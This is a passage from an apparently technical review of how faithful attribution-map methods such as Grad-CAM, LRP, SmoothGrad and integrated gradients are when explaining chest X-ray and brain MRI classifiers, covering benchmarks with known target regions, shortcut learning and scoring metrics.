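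*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on two-dimensional X-rays. On images with and without pneumonia, a B-cos version of ResNet50 was less accurate than the ordinary one (80.5% against 83.5%) but detected 75% of pneumonia cases instead of 51%. Its maps had a distracting grid pattern caused by convolutions with a stride of 2. Replacing these with steps that remove fine detail before reducing the resolution eliminated the pattern and raised the overlap between the maps and the areas that radiologists had marked from about 5% to 10%, but the share of positive contributions inside those areas fell from 24% to about 20%.

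The original maps correctly reproduced a grid pattern that was present in the network's weights for those X-rays.

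## Tests on brain scans where the right answer is known

We cannot tell whether an attribution map is correct from how plausible it looks. The grid pattern in the B-cos maps, for example, looks odd but is correct. Suppose a map for an Alzheimer's classifier highlights the outer edge of the brain. The attribution method may favour edges, or the network may really diagnose the disease from the brain's outline. The map looks the same in both cases, so we cannot judge the method without knowing what the network uses.

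### The outline of the brain

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) investigated this case in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. Skull-stripping software, commonly used to prepare scans, deletes everything outside the brain and leaves a sharp edge against a black background. They suspected that networks learn from this edge, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's cues.

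They used 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex. They prepared the scans in eight ways and trained the same small convolutional network on each version. In six versions they turned every voxel white or black, depending on whether its intensity exceeded a threshold. This removes the contrast between grey and white matter. The average accuracies were:

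| Version of the scan | Skull left in | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original intensities | 71% | 82% |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 63% | 78% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 73% | 80% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78% | 82% |

With the skull removed and the low threshold applied, little more than the shape of the brain remains, yet the network still classified 78% of scans correctly. Tinauer and colleagues computed maps with the positive-only rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Most of the relevance lay along the edge of the tissue. The map from the network trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans correlated at 0.58 with the map from the network trained on these silhouettes, but at only 0.13 with the map from the network trained on scans with the skull left in.

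Both kinds of evidence are limited. The accuracies do not depend on any attribution method, but they come from separately trained networks. They show that the outline is enough for a fairly good diagnosis, but a network given the whole scan may not rely on it. The maps are computed from a network that was given the whole scan, but the positive-only rule tends to reproduce edges whatever the last layers have learned. Two versions of a scan with the same outer edge could therefore produce similar maps even if the networks used different features.

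The brain's outline contains real information about Alzheimer's disease, because the disease shrinks the brain and aligning a scan to a template does not fully remove the shrinkage. A network that uses the outline is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. But the outline also depends on the software that drew it, so a network that relies on it might do worse at a hospital that uses different software.

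### Targets that depend on one region

Siegel and colleagues wanted tasks in which they knew beforehand where the relevant voxels were. One could paint artificial lesions into the scans, but then the network might only learn to detect paint. They left the scans unchanged and altered the quantity that the network had to predict. They used scans of 45,760 people from the UK Biobank and trained three-dimensional versions of ResNet-50 to predict four kinds of target:

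- measurements of a single brain region, corrected for variation shared across the brain
- artificial diseases defined by two such measurements
- the total volume of white matter lesions
- age

The correction is necessary because a network can predict the size of one region from another. For example, if people with a small hippocampus tend to have large ventricles, a network can estimate hippocampus size from the ventricles. A map that highlights the ventricles could then be wrong, or it could correctly show what the network uses.

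To correct the volume of the left hippocampus, Siegel and colleagues took 99 measurements of structures below the cortex and left out all those of the hippocampus on either side. Principal component analysis then found the main patterns in which the remaining measurements vary together. They used these patterns to predict the volume of the hippocampus and kept only what the prediction missed:

corrected volume = measured volume − (b0 + b1·p1 + … + bk·pk)

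Here p1 to pk are one person's values for the first k patterns, and regression gives the coefficients b. For measurements of the cortex, they used a set of 444 patterns. They chose k by eye from maps of the voxels that correlated with the corrected measurement. The value of k ranged from 15 for the volume of the brain stem to 425 for the area of the gyrus rectus, a fold on the underside of the frontal lobe.

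They then trained new networks on scans in which the target region was black. If the corrected measurement depends on that region, these networks should fail. The table gives R², the share of the variation between people that a network can predict, and the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay in the target region before and after the correction:

| Corrected measurement | R², whole scan | R², region blacked out | Correlated voxels in the region |
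|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the left caudate | 0.88 | 0.03 | 14% → 99% |
| Volume of the left hippocampus | 0.72 | 0.04 | 11% → 90% |
| Volume of the left lateral ventricle | 0.71 | 0.00 | 42% → 97% |
| Area of the left orbital gyrus | 0.46 | 0.00 | 13% → 96% |
| Thickness of the left short insular gyrus | 0.27 | 0.00 | 7% → 52% |
| Volume of the brain stem | 0.77 | 0.31 | 10% → 45% |

The correction worked well for most regions but not for the brain stem, whose volume the network could still partly predict from the rest of the scan. Siegel and colleagues also blacked out a margin around each region, but their paper gives its width as both 20 mm and 2 mm. A 20 mm margin around the hippocampus would include several neighbouring structures, so a network could still learn something about the hippocampus from them without the check detecting it.

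For the artificial diseases, they labelled people as patients if one corrected measurement was high and another was low. In the first disease, patients had a large gyrus rectus and a small caudate. In the second, they had a thick postcentral gyrus, a fold near the top of the brain, and a small hippocampus. A good map should highlight both regions. The networks reached accuracies of 83% and 80%, compared with about 75% for calling everyone healthy.

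The lesion task is closer to clinical work. White matter lesions appear as bright spots on a FLAIR scan, a type of MRI that darkens fluid, and their locations vary from person to person. The network predicted their total volume with an R² of 0.93. Separate software drew the lesion outlines that served as the right answer.

Brain age has no right answer of this kind. Siegel and colleagues ranked 101 regions by their values in each person's map and counted how many of the top 17 appeared on a list of 17 regions known to change with age. A random ranking would match about three. They describe this as a plausibility check. Such checks are limited because a network may not use every region that ages.

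### How to score a map

Siegel and colleagues used three measures, all of which ignore the signs of the values.

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total that lies inside the correct region:

relevance mass accuracy = sum of |values| inside the region / sum of |values| in the whole map

For example, the Shapley values in the four-voxel network with a black baseline were 3.67, −1, 1.67 and −0.33. If the correct region were voxels x1 and x2, the relevance mass accuracy would be 4.67 / 6.67, or 70%.

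The true positive rate is the share of maps in which the correct region ranks among the top three. Each region's rank is based on the 99th percentile of its values, so that a small hot spot in a large region still counts. Ranking 101 regions at random would give a true positive rate of about 3%.

The false positive rate is the share of maps with a high value far from the correct region. "Far" means more than 2 cm away, and "high" means above the 99th percentile of the values within 2 cm of the region. A map that highlights both the correct region and an unrelated one can be both a true positive and a false positive.

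Before computing the relevance mass accuracy, they smoothed each map and kept only the highest 1% of its values. Other cutoffs gave nearly the same ranking of methods. Still, the scores describe only the peaks of a map and leave out weak values spread across the brain.

The measures ignore signs, so a map could get a perfect score even if it showed every region pushing the prediction in the wrong direction. The tests therefore measure something different from the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, who examined whether attributions reveal the direction and size of a single pixel's effect.

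### Grad-CAM, LRP and SmoothGrad compared

The table shows the results for eight corrected measurements. Siegel and colleagues tested four combinations of LRP rules, so the table gives the lowest and highest rates among them.

| Corrected measurement | True positives, Grad-CAM | True positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of the pallidum | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
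| Intensity of the putamen | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Volume of the caudate | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Thickness of the short insular gyrus | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Thickness of the postcentral gyrus | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Area of the orbital gyrus | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Area of the gyrus rectus | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

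SmoothGrad found the correct region almost every time and rarely highlighted an unrelated one, except for the postcentral gyrus. Grad-CAM was inconsistent, usually finding the caudate but never the nearby putamen. Applying it to earlier layers, which have a finer grid, did not solve the problem, so its coarse grid is not the only reason. Moving one layer group earlier raised the detection rate to 90% for the pallidum and 65% for the hippocampus, but lowered it to 8% for the caudate.

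LRP often produced patterns in both hemispheres, although the target was in only one. It did better on the lateral ventricles, which have strong contrast. The product of gradient and input, which is the same as LRP with the basic rule, performed well. Siegel and colleagues therefore blame the popular combinations of rules for the errors, not the general idea of passing relevance backwards.

They propose three causes:

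- Rules that favour positive terms may draw relevance towards edges between fluid and tissue.
- The same rules reduce or discard negative contributions. This may help to find an object in a photograph, but when a network predicts a quantity, whatever lowers the prediction matters too.
- Extreme intensities may enlarge the relevance of the voxels that have them.

The table of false positives partly supports the third cause. Two of the four combinations use a "flat" rule in the first layer, which divides relevance equally among the voxels beneath a filter regardless of their intensity. The flat rule lowered the false positive rate in all eight measurements but did not come close to eliminating false positives, so most of the problem must arise in later layers or have another cause. The convergence that Sixt and colleagues found is a possible explanation, because it would make the maps depend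 little on which region the last layers use.

The results also held for a second type of network, DenseNet-121. Yet researchers have mostly used the two methods that failed. Siegel and colleagues consulted a 2021 review of brain imaging studies, which included 23 uses of Grad-CAM and its relatives and 5 of LRP.

### Could relevance outside the region be correct?

Siegel and colleagues treat relevance far from the target region as an error of the attribution method. The check with blacked-out regions does not quite justify this. Suppose that

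measured volume = local part + global part

and that the corrected volume is the local part. The network sees the measured volume in the target region and can estimate the global part from the rest of the brain. To predict the corrected volume, it has to subtract one from the other.

This is Haufe's example of a suppressor variable, with the rest of the brain as the suppressor. If we black out the region, only the global part remains, which is unrelated to the corrected volume, so R² falls to zero. The check therefore succeeds even if the prediction depends on the whole brain. The reverse check, leaving only the target region visible, would show how much the rest of the brain improves the prediction.

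Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that the correction introduces suppressors and that some relevance outside the region may be faithful, but they argue that biomedical maps should favour regions directly related to the target. This preference suits a search for signs of disease but not a description of the network.

Suppressors probably do not account for most of LRP's false positives, because the false positive rate for the hippocampus ranged from 41% to 72% for the same network, depending only on the choice of LRP rules. But suppressors may make SmoothGrad look more complete than it is. If the network estimates the global part from hundreds of thousands of voxels, each voxel has a tiny gradient. The 1% cutoff removes these values, and the false positive rate does not count them because they are lower than the values in the target region.

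### The reverse ranking on photographs

Siegel and colleagues repeated the comparison on 7,769 ImageNet photographs to find out whether brain scans are a special case. They used the two-dimensional ResNet-50 and took the outline of the labelled object as the correct region. LRP and Grad-CAM now had high relevance mass accuracy, while SmoothGrad did comparatively badly. They conclude that developers adjusted LRP and Grad-CAM to photographs, where objects are large and have clear edges, and that these methods do not transfer to the faint, spread-out features of brain scans.

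This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differed in more than the type of image. The brain networks mostly predicted quantities, while the photograph network chose between classes. Siegel and colleagues also discarded negative values for photographs but used their absolute values for brains.

The "correct region" also meant something different for photographs. In the brain tasks, the correction and the blackout check tie the target to its region. Nobody checked that the photograph network uses the whole object and nothing else. If the network recognises a dog by its snout, a map that fills in the entire dog scores higher than one that shows only the snout. LRP and Grad-CAM may therefore have done well on photographs partly because the test gives higher scores to maps of whole objects. One could separate these causes by training the photograph network to predict a quantity whose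 location in the picture is known.

### The multiple sclerosis maps again

These results are relevant to the contradictory maps from the opening section. LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation were among the methods that gave the area around the ventricles more weight in the patients, while SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and the product of gradient and input gave it less.

Multiple sclerosis enlarges the ventricles, so the first group of maps suggests the model mistakes the damage for ageing. The second group suggests the model has learned to discount this damage, perhaps because some people in the training data had the disease without a diagnosis. As far as the published rates show, all the methods that failed the tests with known regions are in the first group, which favours the second interpretation.

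This result is not conclusive. Enlarged ventricles may already have raised the predicted age as far as they can, in which case SmoothGrad would miss their contribution because of saturation. Saturation would not explain the DeepLIFT result, because DeepLIFT compares each scan with the average scan. However, Siegel and colleagues also rescaled every map to its own 99th percentile before comparing the groups, so the ventricles could seem less important in patients only because some other region had become more important.

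A direct test would be to use an image generator to shrink the ventricles in a patient's scan and see whether the predicted age falls. If it does, the model's prediction depends on the ventricles.

### Artificial lesions

In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added lesions to real scans, the approach that Siegel and colleagues rejected. They used two-dimensional slices from about 1,000 healthy adults and placed three to five bright spots in each slice. The spots were round in half of the slices and irregular in the other half. The network had to tell the two kinds of slice apart, so the spots were the only relevant feature.

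To score a map, they took as many of its top-ranked pixels as there were lesion pixels and calculated the percentage that lay in a lesion. If the lesions cover 300 pixels and 240 of the map's top 300 fall inside them, the score is 80%.

Oliveira and colleagues mainly studied how earlier training affects the maps. Medical datasets are often small, so researchers commonly start from a network already trained on another task and then continue training some of its layers. The study compared a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet photographs with one trained to tell whether a brain slice came from a man or a woman. The researchers then trained between one and all five blocks of layers in each network on the lesion task.

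The networks first trained on photographs classified the lesions more accurately. But among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain slices produced better maps with every attribution method. The difference was largest when most layers kept the weights they had learned from photographs. With deconvolution, the maps from these networks showed a regular grid covering the whole brain.

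A hospital that chose its network by accuracy alone could therefore end up with the one that is harder to explain. We can't tell from the experiment whether the worse maps misrepresent the network or correctly show that it responds to irrelevant parts of the brain. Features learned from photographs might well respond to those parts.

The scores also ranged from very good to very poor across images, even though Oliveira and colleagues scored only slices that every network had classified correctly. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the map for any one patient is accurate.

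Some low scores may understate how faithful the maps are. All the lesions in a slice have the same shape, so a network can classify the slice from just one, and a faithful map could leave out the rest. The maps did often miss some lesions. Telling a round lesion from an irregular one also depends mainly on its border, but the score treats its centre as equally important. The corrected measurements avoid the first problem, since each has only one target region, but they share the second, because the volume of the caudate also depends on where its border lies.

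### Maps of Alzheimer's disease against 77 studies

Researchers can also compare attribution maps with what is already known about a disease. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, trained convolutional networks on scans of 250 people with Alzheimer's disease and 252 healthy people. They combined 77 earlier studies, with 3,817 participants, into one map of where the disease reduces brain tissue. They then used the Dice coefficient to measure how much this map overlapped with the average map from each attribution method.

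The comparison first used 10,000 artificial scans made from scans of 250 healthy people. The hippocampus had been brightened in half of the artificial scans, so the right answer was known.

| Map | Overlap with the brightened hippocampus | Overlap with the 77 studies | Smoothing for the best match with the 77 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.55 | 4 mm |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.54 | 8 mm |
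| LRP | 0.77 | 0.50 | 7 mm |
| Weights of a linear model | 0.74 | 0.48 | 12 mm |

Wang and colleagues conclude that all three methods capture the pattern of the disease and that integrated gradients does so best. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results from Siegel and colleagues, which sound less favourable to LRP.

Wang and colleagues tried 17 degrees of smoothing and 50 thresholds for each map and reported the best of the 850 combinations. Choosing the best combination helps noisy maps most. Without smoothing, the overlap fell by up to 0.18 for LRP and by more than 0.3 for the linear weights. They also averaged the maps of all 502 people, which hides errors that differ from person to person. They had removed the white matter and ventricles from the scans, so LRP could not assign relevance to the ventricles, as it had in the UK Biobank tests.

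A more basic limit is that overlap with the disease does not measure how faithfully a map describes a model. The weights of a linear model (last row of the table) describe exactly how its score responds to each voxel, yet they had the lowest overlap. The comparison is more useful for judging whether a map could serve as a guide to the disease.

### Brain-age maps against known signs of ageing

*The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* used LRP to explain ensembles of brain-age networks, and found that the maps were closely related to almost all the signs of ageing it considered. The maps correlated strongly with ventricular volume, cortical thickness, cerebellar volume and the condition of major nerve tracts. LRP again looks better here than in the tests with known regions.

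The reason may be that this study compared people, while Siegel and colleagues compared places within a map. For each person, the study summed the relevance in a region, then correlated these sums with the region's volume or thickness across participants aged 18 to 82. Relevance in LRP adds up to the score, so the values in each person's map summed to the difference between the predicted age and the average age.

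A useless method could always assign 20% of this difference to the ventricles, whatever the network does. It would assign them +2 years in someone whose predicted age is 10 years above the average, and −2 years in someone 10 years below. Older people have larger ventricles, so even this method would produce a strong correlation between relevance and ventricular volume. A high correlation therefore does not show that the network measures the ventricles. Comparing people with the same predicted age but ventricles of different sizes would remove this effect.

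The study's test of perivascular spaces, the small fluid-filled gaps around blood vessels, does not have this problem, because it compared these spaces with the rest of the same person's brain. Perivascular spaces become more common with age, but according to the maps, the networks did not consistently use them. This result may still be due to the method, because fluid is almost black on a T1-weighted scan and LRP gives no relevance to a voxel with an intensity of zero. The researchers therefore widened the spaces by one or two voxels to include their borders.

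The maps also gave the cerebellum more importance than the researchers had expected. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* raises the possibility that this attribution is incorrect. The false positives in the UK Biobank tests make that more likely than it seemed at the time, but the networks may instead have found a sign of ageing in the cerebellum that researchers had overlooked.

The same doubt applies to *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, in which LRP ranked the lateral ventricles highest for both networks. If a map like this came with the predicted age of 71, the clinician could ask for a SmoothGrad map of the same scan and check whether it also highlights the ventricles.
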